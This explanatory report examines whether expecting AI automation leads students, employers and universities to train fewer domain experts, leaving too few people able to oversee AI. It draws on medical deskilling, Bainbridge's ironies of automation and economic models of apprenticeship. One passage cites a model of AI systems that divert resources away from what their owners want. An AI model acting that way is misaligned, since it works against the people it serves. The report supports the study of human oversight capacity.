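# Expected automation, training choices and the future supply of human experts to oversee AI

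## The question and the terms it needs

People choose what to study years before they start the job it leads to, so their choice depends partly on what they expect that job to be. A student in the United States who starts college in 2026 and is considering radiology, the interpretation of X-rays and other medical scans, would finish training in 2040, after four years of college, four of medical school, five of internship and residency, and a one-year fellowship. By then AI may write the first draft of most scan reports, and hospitals may want radiologists to catch the errors. If the student chooses another field in 2026 because they expect AI to read the scans, there will be one fewer person trained to check those drafts.

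One such decision hardly matters, but if many students decided the same way, and the hospitals, firms and universities that train them did too, there might be too few people who can judge whether AI does the work well. A domain expert here means a person trained and practiced in the field the AI works in, such as a radiologist or a translator. The training pipeline is the path to becoming one, from choosing what to study through a first job to independent expertise.

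### Giving up a skill early, and other ways to end up without it

Anticipatory skill disinvestment means learning or teaching a skill less because one expects machines to take it over, before they have done so. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton recommended it in 2016 when he said that people should stop training radiologists. A student can disinvest by choosing another major, an employer by ending an apprenticeship, and a university by dropping a course.

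Students may decide not to train for a job because they expect a machine to do the work. That expectation can be correct and still cause a shortage if students overlook the need for people with the same skill to check the machine.

Displacement is the loss of jobs that automation has already taken over. It can shrink the supply of experts even if no one is trying to predict future automation. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models an economy in which novices learn by working alongside experts. In the model, when automation leaves fewer positions than there are novices, those without a position never become experts, even if they want to.

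Two more terms come mostly from medicine. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, define deskilling as the loss of skills a person once had, and never-skilling as the failure to develop essential ones. The usual example of deskilling is a study of colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI that helps doctors spot adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer), doctors working without it found at least one adenoma in 22.4 percent of procedures, down from 28.4 percent before. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, note that the study was observational, so a change in effort or in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

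Never-skilling is harder to see because doctors who never acquire a skill still enroll, graduate and find jobs, so every count of the profession includes them as experts. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, describes how it might happen. A doctor learns to recognize an unfamiliar illness by telling it apart from similar ones, and if AI does that sorting, the mental pattern may never form. However, Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, found few data and conflicting reports, including one in which radiology residents made fewer errors after working with AI.

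Some cases are borderline. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that even the most capable students "may rationally choose to sidestep the learning process" because classmates who rely on AI produce more in the meantime. This is a training choice, but students make it for an immediate advantage and could do so without any view about the future job market.

### What overseeing AI involves

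Human oversight means people checking, correcting or stopping what an AI system does, in training, testing or use. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide it into monitoring and intervening. Their example is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects an error in the AI's report on one patient, while a senior radiologist audits decisions across many patients. They argue that to intervene, an overseer must understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. Translators routinely do a version of this job, called post-editing, when they correct a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch.

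The radiologist in this example could have read the scan alone. Scalable oversight covers methods that let people judge AI work they could not reliably judge unaided, often with help from other AI. The research agenda in the UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. The methods try to reduce a hard judgment to an easier one that people can make reliably. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them.

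*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) says a person is still needed to oversee AI because many tasks have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, so no automatic test can settle whether the AI did them well. Much of the argument depends on a separate question, which is how much that person has to know about the field.

### Bainbridge's operators

The worry is older than modern AI. Bainbridge (1983) first stated it in *Ironies of Automation*, writing about chemical plants, power stations and cockpits where computers had taken over routine control and left human operators to watch and to step in when something went wrong. Bainbridge saw that most of these operators had previously run the process by hand, and reported "some concern" that automated systems were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have".

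An operator who faces an unusual fault has to invent a response, which requires a working knowledge of how the plant behaves. In Bainbridge's account, such knowledge develops only through use, with feedback on whether it worked, and classroom teaching without practical exercises has little lasting effect. Former manual operators got this practice by doing their jobs, but their successors would start out as monitors and get almost none. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggests some hands-on control in each shift, or practice on simulators, but notes that simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen.

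Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the point to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. They argue that long use of such systems wears down the abilities that oversight requires, and that some users may never acquire the field's basic skills.

Gan and Gan add an economic reason why an organization might knowingly let this happen. In their model, staff and an automated checker both look for errors, and a better checker makes additional human skill less valuable while the checker works. In their numerical illustration, an organization with the best checker catches 99.3 percent of errors, compared with 86.8 percent for one with the worst. But the organization with the best checker stops paying for practice, and when the checker first fails, its staff catch only 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent in the organization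 with the worst checker. These numbers come from assumed parameters, not measurements of a real workplace.

In all of this, skills fade after the machine arrives. In anticipatory skill disinvestment, people would stop learning before the machine arrived, because they expected it. This would also reduce the number of people in the profession, whereas Bainbridge's control room still had an operator, though an underpracticed one.

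### The argument as a chain of five claims

The worry about expected automation and oversight comes down to five claims:

1. People who choose a field, or who decide whom to train, expect machines to take over its work.
2. Because they expect this, they learn or teach the skill less.
3. The stock of domain experts shrinks as a result.
4. Overseeing AI in the field requires those experts.
5. Nothing else fills the gap in time.

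Surveys could show that the argument's first step is wrong. If students drawn to accounting mostly think that AI will make accountants more productive and no less in demand, they have no AI-related reason to avoid the field. A measure of AI exposure does not show what they think, since it gives only the share of an occupation's or a course's tasks that AI could do or speed up, not whether AI will replace people or help them. People may also fail to look ahead. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) models this opposite mistake, in which a shortsighted planner directs students into the middling level of skill that automation hits hardest.

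Students who firmly expect their field to be automated may still enroll at the same rate as those who do not, because they like the subject or see no safer option. They may even study harder, hoping to be among the few whom employers keep. Either finding would mean that expecting automation does not deter students from training.

Whether fewer learners means fewer experts depends on which stage of the training pipeline limits the number who qualify. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) describes experts as a stock that a flow of beginners has to replenish, and warns that a firm that does not hire juniors today will lack seniors in 15 years. But if a specialty has 1,000 training places and 1,500 qualified applicants, it can lose a third of those applicants and still fill every place. Later retirement or recruitment from abroad can also maintain the stock for a while. If the number of newly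 qualified experts held steady while student interest fell, that would therefore be evidence against the claim that the stock shrinks.

The need for experts would be doubtful if people without training in a field could use AI assistance to catch errors about as well as trained people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that this is possible. Non-experts choosing between two statements were right 41.3 percent of the time before reading an AI debate and 57.6 percent after it, a real gain but still not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The need would disappear if AI became so reliable in a field that human review no longer prevented enough harm to justify it.

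A shortage should raise pay and draw students back, but a college entrant who responded to a shortage of radiologists in 2036 would, on the schedule above, finish in 2050. Gan and Gan calculate the general case. If an organization loses 10 percent of its checking ability each period and new training takes four periods to count, it must start with 1.372 units to avoid falling below 1, because three such losses reduce 1.372 to 1. A substitute that arrived sooner would count against the claim that new experts would come too late. Gan and Gan note that simulation with deliberate practice has beaten traditional clinical training for specific medical skills, so a shorter route to competence is conceivable. AI might also do the judging, although Carro and colleagues got mixed results when weaker AI models replaced the human judges.

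The argument needs all five claims to be true, which is less likely than it may seem. If each claim had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it (a number chosen only for illustration), the chance that all five hold would be 0.8⁵, or about one in three. But the claims about the stock of experts, the need for them and the lack of substitutes do not depend on anyone's forecast, and displacement of beginners could produce the same shortage. So a finding that students are not acting on expectations would rule out one cause of a future shortage but not others.

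### When a fall in training counts as anticipation

Falling enrollment in a field exposed to AI may reflect students' judgment of the technology, and Lichtenberg (2026) interprets a shift in majors this way in *College students are voting with their feet on AI*. But Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026), in *Passion vs. paycheck*, list loan costs and a softer job market alongside fears about AI as pressures on the same students. We can't tell from enrollment totals alone which of these changed their choices.

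In later sections, a fall in training therefore counts as evidence of anticipation only if something ties it to beliefs about the future, and not to present job losses, visas, tuition, budgets or relabeled degrees. Each of these can cause the same decline. Fewer visas reduce the number of foreign students, whatever those students think of AI. A university short of money may close a program that students still want. When a department moves its programming students into a new data science degree, the old degree shrinks even though the students still learn much the same things. Employers also have a reason to train less even if they expect no automation, because much of what they teach is general training, in skills that other employers value, and trained workers can take those skills elsewhere.

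Current job losses are the hardest of these explanations to rule out. Students have long chosen careers based on the job market at the time, though they start work years later. This can cause a cobweb cycle, in which a profession alternates between shortage and glut. A drop in applications caused by current job losses should reverse once hiring recovers. Anticipation of automation would be easiest to see in a field where applications fall even though jobs are plentiful.

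Experiments can provide even better evidence by changing what people believe and observing what they then do. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) reports an experiment with employers in German tax advice. Employers whose beliefs about automation shifted in response to the experiment became more likely to plan investment in digital skills and AI-related training. This does not show a retreat from training, but the study records intentions and concerns new skills more than the old ones an overseer might need.

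Where no experiment exists, the next best evidence is a record of what individual students believed when they chose their training. Even with that record, it is hard to separate the effect of current job prospects from the effect of expected future ones, because people base their expectations partly on what they see around them. A student whose older sister cannot find a programming job in 2026 may also expect such jobs to be scarce in 2036. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to compare students who have the same view of today's job market but different expectations for ten years from now.

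## How expecting automation changes what it pays to learn

### The value of a skill that machines may take over

A student who treats training purely as an investment compares its cost with the extra pay it will bring. Suppose a skill takes L years to learn and then pays a premium of w dollars a year, over what the student would otherwise earn, for a career of T years. The student discounts later income at a yearly rate r, because a dollar in 2040 is worth less to them than a dollar now. Finally, there is a yearly chance λ (lambda) that automation ends the premium for good. Automation can arrive during training as well as after it, so the chance that the premium still exists t years from now is e^(−λt). The value today of the whole stream of premiums is then

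V = w/(r+λ) × [e^(−(r+λ)L) − e^(−(r+λ)(L+T))]

The risk of automation enters this formula in the same way as the discount rate, so a 5 percent yearly risk has the same effect as five extra points of interest. With a premium of $40,000, a career of 35 years and a discount rate of 4 percent, the values are:

| Length of training | No risk of automation | 5 percent yearly risk | Share of value left |
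|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $642,000 | $297,000 | 46 percent |
| 10 years | $505,000 | $173,000 | 34 percent |

The longer training loses a larger share of its value, though the two losses are close in dollars ($332,000 and $345,000). In both cases, the risk cuts the value of a career, counted from graduation, to 56 percent. The difference in share comes from the years before graduation, because the premium has an 82 percent chance of lasting through four years of training but only a 61 percent chance of lasting through ten.

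The share matters because the cost of training does not fall when the expected risk of automation rises. Suppose the ten-year training costs $200,000 in today's money, counting tuition and lost pay. It is clearly worth taking if there is no risk of automation, but not if the yearly risk is above about 4.3 percent. At 4.3 percent, automation arrives after 23 years on average, and the premium is more likely than not to still exist when the student graduates. So a student can rationally turn down long training without believing that automation is near.

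Training in stages weakens this effect because nobody has to commit to radiology at 18. The American student from the previous section who enters college in 2026 is 14 years from practicing radiology. If the premium has a 5 percent risk of disappearing each year, it has about an even chance of lasting that long. A medical graduate choosing a specialty has only six years of training left, which raises the chance to 74 percent.

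The student's choice also depends on what else they could do. The premium is a difference between two careers, so if AI threatens both equally, the student has less reason to swap one for the other. They would still have some reason to prefer whichever takes less time to learn.

### Reasons the premium could rise

The formula assumes that automation wipes out the premium. If automation instead multiplied the premium by m, the value of training would be m times its value without automation risk, plus (1 − m) times its value under the original formula. If people who can check AI end up earning a premium 50 percent larger (m = 1.5), the value of the ten-year training rises from $505,000 to $671,000, a gain of 33 percent, while the four-year training gains 27 percent. The value of longer training therefore depends more on what the student expects, whether the premium is expected to rise or fall.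 Economists who model this mostly disagree, in effect, about whether m is above or below one, and for whom.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI makes tasks cheap to carry out, the human capacity to verify the results will become the scarce resource, and income will move toward people who can verify them and accept liability for them. But where a task is complex and its results are easy to measure, they expect pay to fall toward the cost of computing, however long the training took. On this account, years of study protect someone's income only if the work remains hard for a machine to judge.

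*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the effect on education is ambiguous without a reliable estimate of the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. For example, a hospital may not be allowed to release a scan report until a radiologist has signed it. Cheap AI drafts do not replace the signature, so if they lead doctors to order more scans, the hospital needs more radiologists. If the hospital can release unsigned reports, the same drafts reduce the need for radiologists. The paper does predict that the most valuable skills will shift away from analysis, writing and programming and toward social skills and judgment under uncertainty. This shift is a problem for oversight, since someone reviewing AI-written code presumably needs to know how to program.

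*The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) argues that humans' lasting advantage is first-personal experience, which is missing from the text AI learns from. In Wong's model, cheaper AI raises pay for work that draws on such experience. Haircuts are more expensive in rich countries for a similar reason. Barbers are hardly more productive than they were a century ago, but their pay has to keep up with pay in other jobs. The effect would seem to raise pay more for nurses than for people who read medical images.

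Students also choose subjects for reasons other than pay. In *College Majors*, a review of research on how students choose, Patnaik, Wiswall and Zafar (2020) find that earnings are not the only determinant and that other considerations, such as parental approval and the balance between work and family, probably play a large role. American graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics earn about 25 to 30 percent more on average than those in the humanities, social sciences and education, yet many students choose the lower-paid fields. Family circumstances seem to matter too. Among graduates whose parents both had degrees, 8.0 percent had majored in fine arts, compared with 2.1 percent of those whose parents had none. A forecast of automation reduces only the part of a subject's appeal that comes from future pay.

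### How strongly students respond to future income

*Field Choice, Skill Specificity, and Labor Market Disruptions* (Smeets, Tian and Traiberman, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to quantify this. In its model, students leaving high school look ahead and compare 15 fields by expected lifetime income and by how much they like each one. After graduating, they choose among 22 occupations and can later switch, with a penalty. The paper estimates the model from Danish registers covering 1996 to 2019, which link people's careers to their college applications. Applicants rank up to eight programs, and those rankings reveal which fields a student sees as close alternatives.

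Danish students do respond to money when they choose a field. A 1 percent rise in a field's lifetime value, meaning everything a graduate can expect from working life, increases entry into it by 0.92 percent, or 0.14 percentage points. That 1 percent is a larger sum than the premium in the formula above. The response is largest in the group most drawn to medicine and nursing, about a fifth of students. There, the same change moves the share choosing a field by 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 points in the other groups. If that pattern holds elsewhere, forecasts about medical work would change more students' choices than forecasts about teaching.

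Smeets and colleagues then simulated the wide adoption of large language models. Starting from the Danish economy of 2018, they changed productivity in each occupation according to a published estimate of its exposure to AI, which is highest for accounting, secretarial work and administration. They compared the long-run results under three sets of rules for students:

| | Fields fixed | Current Danish rules | No caps or high school tracks |
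|---|---|---|---|
| Students who change field | 0 percent | 3.5 percent | 26.7 percent |
| Graduates who change occupation | 16.9 percent | 18.3 percent | 29.4 percent |
| Average change in lifetime income | +13.3 percent | +15.4 percent | +24.6 percent |
| Graduates who lose income | 40.3 percent | 40.0 percent | 41.7 percent |

The income figures cover only college graduates. Total output grows by 28 to 29 percent under all three sets of rules, and the authors infer that losses among workers without a degree offset some of the graduates' gains.

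In a separate simulation with no AI, removing the caps on popular programs and the limits tied to high school tracks led 19.8 percent of students to change field. Most of the 26.7 percent in the last column therefore probably changed field to get into programs they already wanted, rather than to avoid AI. With the limits gone, enrollment in law rises substantially, although law is one of the fields most exposed to AI. Exposure varies little from field to field, and Smeets and colleagues attribute most of the movement to preferences.

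In the simulation, even a large AI shock moves few students under the current rules, and mostly between neighboring fields. This is some evidence against the idea that expecting AI would empty whole professions, at least when AI affects most fields about equally. But the simulation compares two settled states of the economy and leaves out the years in between, when students do not know what AI will be able to do. It also takes the decision to attend college as given and treats every degree as five years of study, so it cannot show whether the longest training programs would lose the most students.

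### Forecasts that defeat or fulfill themselves

A forecast can be self-defeating if people act on it. If many students avoid a field because they expect machines to take it over, few people will be trained in it. If the machines then turn out worse than expected, employers will compete for the few who did train.

Palazzo (2026), in *Rethinking Investments in Human Capital in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, models how expected automation affects 14 kinds of training in the United States. Students in the model dislike risk, so they mark down a field's expected pay by a penalty that grows with their uncertainty about how AI will affect the field. Architecture, the most uncertain field, loses 4 percent of its workers even though expected demand for them rises, or 7 percent with a larger penalty. Their departure raises expected pay for those who stay. After all such adjustments, expected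 pay in every field is within 6 percent of where it began.

The size of this flight depends heavily on one assumption. Palazzo measures uncertainty by the gap between the tasks AI could do in an occupation and the tasks it does now, rather than by asking students how uncertain they are, and then scales the result so that the average penalty is 10 percent of pay.

Palazzo's equations can also show how far a false forecast corrects itself. Suppose students wrongly believe that demand for a small field will drop by 10 percent. With the model's parameters, about 6 percent fewer people train for it, and the resulting shortage raises pay by about 2 percent. If the forecast is right, the drop in trainees limits the fall in pay to about 8 percent. These corrections are small because employers in the model can fairly easily manage with fewer workers. Where the law requires a qualified person to sign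 off on each case, a 6 percent shortage would probably raise pay by much more.

The correction also requires students to anticipate one another's choices. Palazzo's students do, and some stay because they expect enough others to leave to make their skills scarce. Students who look only at current pay would miss the shortage, as they do in a cobweb cycle, because pay will not reflect it until the smaller classes graduate. No one can look up in 2026 what a radiologist will earn in 2040. *Training for Obsolescence?* attributes the shortsighted planning mentioned earlier to this lack of information about future pay. It argues that schools see that AI makes some skills easier to teach, but not that it will also lower the pay for them. A pilot survey of 20 educators gave this some support. The skills they expected AI to help teach tended to rank high on an index of future automation (rank correlation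 0.38), though language models generated the index. This mistake might help the supply of overseers. A school that kept teaching programming after employers stopped paying much for it would still produce people who could check a machine's code, provided they had learned to program without AI doing their exercises.

A forecast of automation becomes self-fulfilling when people's response to it removes the capacity to train new experts. Suppose a university keeps its translation program open only if at least 15 students enroll each year, and 20 usually do. Six of them choose other subjects because they expect machines to do all translation. The program closes, so a 30 percent fall in enrollment also ends training for the 14 students who still wanted it. If translators' pay doubles ten years later, students will want to enroll again, but the university will first have to hire teachers from a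 profession that has stopped growing.

High pay can also help make the forecast come true, because the more a translator costs, the more a client saves by accepting the machine's translation unchecked. In the formula, scarcity then raises both the premium w and the yearly risk λ. But Catalini and colleagues point out that senior professionals help automate their own work by turning what they know into AI training data, so a field with fewer experts may also automate more slowly.

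A self-fulfilling forecast that machines will replace translators is hard to tell from one that would have come true anyway, because in both cases the number of translators falls and machines do the work. The quality of the machine translations differs, but with few translators left, fewer people could judge it.

### What waiting is worth

Someone who is unsure about AI can also put off the decision to train. *Real Options and Human Capital Investment* (Jacobs, 2007) explains why waiting can be sensible even for a person who does not mind risk. Nobody can sell a degree or recover the years spent on it, so a person who enrolls today gives up the chance to learn more first and stay out if the news is bad. The economist Gary Becker made a similar point in 1964, noting that the long time needed to collect the return on training gives people a reason to postpone it.

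In Jacobs's example, higher education pays €15,000 a year more than unskilled work. After a year, that premium will rise or fall by half, with equal probability. Enrolling at once is worth €4,702 after costs, so a student following the ordinary rule would enroll. But waiting a year and enrolling only if the premium rises is worth €30,302, which makes the option to wait worth €25,600. That option raises the premium needed to justify enrolling at once from about €14,400 to €25,343. Jacobs chose the numbers to make the effect visible, and they are not estimates.

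In the same model, the premium needed to justify enrolling at once depends on how likely and how severe the bad outcome is, not on how good the good outcome might be. Waiting is valuable because it lets a person avoid the bad outcome, while the good outcome will still be available a year later. So a student who thinks AI is as likely to ruin radiology as a career as it is to make radiologists rich has a reason to wait, even if radiologists would earn still more in the good outcome.

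The case for waiting is weaker than this example suggests, because the student in it learns everything after one year. Jacobs says that this setup suits doubts about one's own ability better than doubts about the job market. Waiting a year in 2026 would probably tell a student only a little about AI in 2040, and it would cost a year of pay at the end of a career. Students can also still change course after enrolling. *The Option Value of Human Capital* describes two options that already limit the risk of college: students can quit once they learn what they are likely to earn, and graduates can take jobs that do not require a degree.

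A student can also keep options open by choosing a broad field. Smeets and colleagues found that when pay in an occupation falls by 1 percent, business graduates are about six times as likely to leave it as graduates in nursing and similar health fields. More than three quarters of education graduates become teachers. Uncertainty about AI should therefore push cautious students toward general degrees, though overseeing AI may require specialized skills that are useless in other work. Waiting a year does one student little harm, but if a whole class waits, there will be a gap in the supply of new experts when that class would have graduated. Later students can fill the gap only if programs have room.

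### Benefits that nobody pays the overseer for

Even if every student forecast AI progress perfectly, there could still be too few overseers, because people choose training by what it pays them, and much of the benefit of catching an error goes to someone else. If a reviewer notices that an AI system has missed a tumor, the patient gains far more than the reviewer's salary reflects. Other hospitals that use the system, but don't pay the reviewer, also gain if the vendor fixes the fault.

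In the earlier example, with a 5 percent yearly risk of automation, the ten-year training is worth $173,000 to the student and costs $200,000, so the student is right to decline. Now suppose the skill would also spare other people $20,000 of harm a year, for which nobody pays. If that benefit ends when the premium does, it is worth $86,000 today. The training is then worth $259,000 to society, including the student, so society loses $59,000 when the student declines. But the benefit may outlast the premium, since employers could stop paying extra for the skill while the public still needs people who can judge the machine. The benefit alone would then be worth $253,000, more than the training costs.

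*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies the same logic to a related activity, making valid tests of what AI can do. A company that makes such a test captures only a fraction of the test's value to society, so it spends too little on making it, including on recruiting experts. Under standard assumptions about costs and benefits, this holds for any fraction below one. The size of the shortfall depends on the fraction, which the model does not specify.

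Some private demand for checking would remain. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models owners whose AI systems divert resources away from what the owners want. These owners gain directly from verification, and because the first small amount costs almost nothing, buying some is always worthwhile. They have less incentive to check for errors that hurt outsiders. Catalini and colleagues argue that companies using unverified AI keep the gains while part of the risk falls on everyone else, and that competition rewards them for it.

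The market wage for overseeing AI is too low, which is a different problem from the one Becker identified in training at work. In his case, an employer who pays for general skills may lose the trained worker to a rival, but the skill still earns its full market wage somewhere. The size of the shortfall in the wage for oversight depends largely on who pays for mistakes. A hospital that has to compensate every patient harmed by a missed tumor has good reason to hire a reviewer who would have seen it, and the reviewer's salary gives students a reason to train.

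## Why employers might stop training beginners

### How beginners pay for their training

An employer who trains a beginner does not own the resulting skill. Suppose a worker produces $50,000 a year before training and $80,000 after it, and the training costs $60,000. If the training is general, other employers will offer the trained worker close to $80,000. The employer who paid for the training has to match those offers, so it never gets its $60,000 back. Becker concluded that firms will not pay for general training but that workers will, by accepting low wages while they learn. *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) reviews reasons why real employers still pay for some of it. For example, rivals may be unable to tell how much a worker has learned, which lets the current employer pay trained workers less than they are worth.

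Most beginners cannot pay cash for their training, and a lender cannot repossess expertise if they default on a loan. Instead, they work in exchange for training. *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2019) finds that in the most profitable apprenticeship for the employer, the apprentice works inefficiently hard for low or no wages. Law firms have a better-paid version of this arrangement. According to *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, a firm can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. At 2,000 hours a year, that would bring in $800,000 to $1.2 million.

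If AI reviews the contracts, the associate has much less work to offer in exchange for training. Becker's employers worried that trained workers would leave, but Garicano worries that beginners will produce nothing of value even while they stay. He told Epoch AI, a research organization, about a McKinsey partner who said that AI could already do a junior researcher's job. Employment of young workers has also weakened in occupations exposed to AI, though that alone does not show the cause. Four economic models of how employers might respond differ on when training would fall and who would lose it.

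### When a beginner is still worth teaching

Garicano and Luis Rayo first modeled apprenticeship without AI, in *Relational knowledge transfers* (2017). In their model, an expert teaches a novice who has no money, cannot borrow and may leave at any time with whatever they have learned. The expert therefore teaches slowly, holding back enough knowledge to make the novice stay, and meanwhile keeps everything the novice produces. The most profitable arrangement follows a "1/e rule" (e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718). The expert begins by teaching the novice, for free, enough to produce 1/e, or about 37 percent, of what a fully trained person produces. The novice then works in exchange for the rest of the knowledge.

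A simplified version shows where e comes from. Let a fully trained person produce H dollars a year, and let both sides discount future income at a yearly rate r. A novice who can already produce y dollars a year could leave and earn y from now on. Staying for s more years without pay leads to H a year after that. So the novice stays only if y is no more than H × e^(−rs). If training lasts T years, the expert's takings are worth

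T × H × e^(−rT)

in today's money. Longer training gives the expert more years of takings, but the novice has to start at a lower level. The total is highest when T = 1/r, and the novice then starts at H/e. At a discount rate of 10 percent, training lasts ten years, even though the expert in this model could teach everything at once.

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) adds to the model AI that can do all the work below some level of knowledge and may also make experts more productive. The effect on training depends on the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e, training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. The 1/e rule suggests this is because the expert would have started the novice at H/e anyway, and AI has not reached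 that level. If the ratio is below e, the expert has to give away more knowledge before the novice is useful, which leaves less to sell. In the simplified version, training then lasts ln(ratio)/r years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The table applies this to a law firm, using a discount rate of 10 percent and invented output figures. The last column gives the present value of the firm's takings, before subtracting the cost of recruiting the novice and getting them started.

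| | Trained lawyer's yearly output | Output of a novice who just beats AI | Ratio | Length of training | Firm's takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $300,000 | none needed | none | 10 years | $1.10 million |
| AI does some junior work | $400,000 | $120,000 | 3.3 | 10 years | $1.47 million |
| AI does most junior work | $400,000 | $250,000 | 1.6 | 4.7 years | $1.18 million |
| AI does nearly all junior work | $400,000 | $350,000 | 1.1 | 1.3 years | $0.47 million |

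With a ratio of 1.6, the firm still earns slightly more than it did before AI, because trained lawyers have become more productive. Training can therefore continue after the ratio falls below e. It collapses when AI gets close enough to the trained lawyer that the firm's takings no longer cover the cost of taking someone on. If that cost is $500,000, the firm stops hiring in the last row. Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, likewise warns that collapse is a particular risk where these costs are high.

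The definition of the ratio changed between drafts. An earlier draft by Garicano and Rayo divided the graduate's output by what AI produces alone, and Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) still uses that definition. The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose AI alone produces work worth $130,000, while the least skilled lawyer who can improve on it produces $160,000 with its help. For a graduate who produces $400,000, the old ratio is 3.1 and the new one is 2.5, so only the old ratio exceeds e.

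The firm may stop hiring because of a forecast, even before AI can do any of the work. In the first row of the table, each of the ten years of training brings in about $110,000 in today's money. If the partners expect AI to make junior work worthless after four years, they can count on only $441,000, which is less than the $500,000 it costs to take someone on. Teaching faster would reduce the loss, but a firm that could not do so would turn the beginner away. This would be anticipatory skill disinvestment by an employer, and it requires only that the firm recover its costs slowly.

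The most doubtful assumption is that the expert controls how fast the novice learns. The 2013 model sets no technical limit on the speed of teaching, so cutting an apprenticeship from 10 years to 4.7 would make the novice an expert sooner. If radiologists learn by reading thousands of scans, a hospital that can afford to keep a trainee for only half the usual time may produce a half-trained radiologist, who would still be counted as an expert.

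### Losing the best teachers

Training can also get worse even when every beginner has a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* models an economy in which people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each novice works for one expert, learns tacit knowledge, or practical skill that is hard to write down, and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. Novices have no savings and cannot borrow, and wages cannot fall below zero, so novices cannot pay for a place. The best experts therefore have more applicants than places.

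Suppose there are 20 novices and four experts, and each expert has a skill of 100. Each expert runs one project that needs five novices. If AI takes over 20% of the novices' work, each project needs only four. The four novices this frees can work for a fifth expert, whose skill is 50. Output rises immediately because five projects are running instead of four, and nobody loses a job. But four of the 20 novices now learn from a weaker expert, so the average skill of the next generation is 90 instead of 100.

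In the model, the economy grows because only the more skilled experts take on novices, and each teaches several, so the best methods spread. Automation that moves novices to weaker experts slows that spread. It also slows growth for a long time, because those novices later become weaker teachers.

The automation that replaces novices' work also makes expertise more valuable, so novices would be willing to pay to keep their places with the best experts. They cannot, because they have only their labor to offer and AI has made it less useful. An expert who replaces a novice with a machine therefore ignores much of the income the novice would have earned later. As a result, the total income of present and future generations can be lower than if society had never adopted the technology.

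Automation can have the opposite effect if it saves experts' own time. An expert who needs 20 percent fewer novices per project will teach as many as before if they run 25 percent more projects. If they run more than that, skills spread faster. Technology that creates new tasks for novices also leads the best experts to hire more of them. According to the paper, early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, perhaps because the time savings are still small or an expert can supervise only so much. But there is little direct evidence on which experts young workers now learn from, beyond anecdotes about graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

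The effect in this example would not show up in a count of experts, since all 20 novices become experts. It would matter for oversight if some of AI's errors were so subtle that only the best experts could catch them. The effect is probably weaker in reality, because people do not learn everything from one boss. A junior programmer also learns from colleagues, published code and later employers, which might make up for a poor first mentor.

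### The missing junior loop

Catalini and colleagues are more pessimistic because they expect the practice itself to disappear. They treat expertise as a stock that people build up by doing routine work, and they call the result of AI taking over that work the "missing junior loop". Firms that automate entry-level jobs also remove the practice that would have produced future verifiers, just as more AI work needs verifying.

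The simplest equation for a stock of this kind is

S(next year) = (1 − δ) × S(this year) + aE + bP

Here S is the stock of expertise, E is time spent in formal study and P is time spent practicing on real work. An hour of study adds a units of expertise, and an hour of practice adds b. The share of the stock that disappears each year as people forget, retire or die is δ (delta). If δ is 5 percent, study adds 1 unit a year and practice adds 4, a stock of 100 units stays at 100, because the 5 units gained replace the 5 lost.

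If AI takes away three quarters of the practice, only 2 units a year come in, and the stock eventually falls to 40. But it falls slowly, to 86 after five years and 76 after ten, so an employer could automate junior work for years before running short of people to check it. To keep the stock at 100 without the lost practice, study would have to add four times as much as before.

The decline could be faster because experts also help train the AI that replaces them, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the "codifier's curse". A senior lawyer paid to correct AI's contracts has little reason to refuse, since AI will probably learn from other lawyers anyway. The corrections make automation cheaper, but checking AI's work still takes human time. Catalini and colleagues expect this to lead to firms where people decide what they want, machines do the work, and a shrinking group of senior staff vouches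 for it.

However, the same transfer of knowledge could lead firms to hire more beginners. In a simulation in *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026), juniors using AI gradually take over tasks that once needed a senior, at about a third of the cost. In every version where demand for juniors dips and recovers, the low point is in 2027. In the main version, juniors' share of staff then rises from 58 percent to 66 percent by 2035. But juniors can become seniors only by practicing on tasks that AI does not cover, and there are fewer of those each year. The firm loses no output until 2032, then 1.5 percent by 2035 and 9 percent by 2050. These dates are uncertain because they depend on how fast AI absorbs expert knowledge, which Catrinescu says is the least well-identified number in the model.

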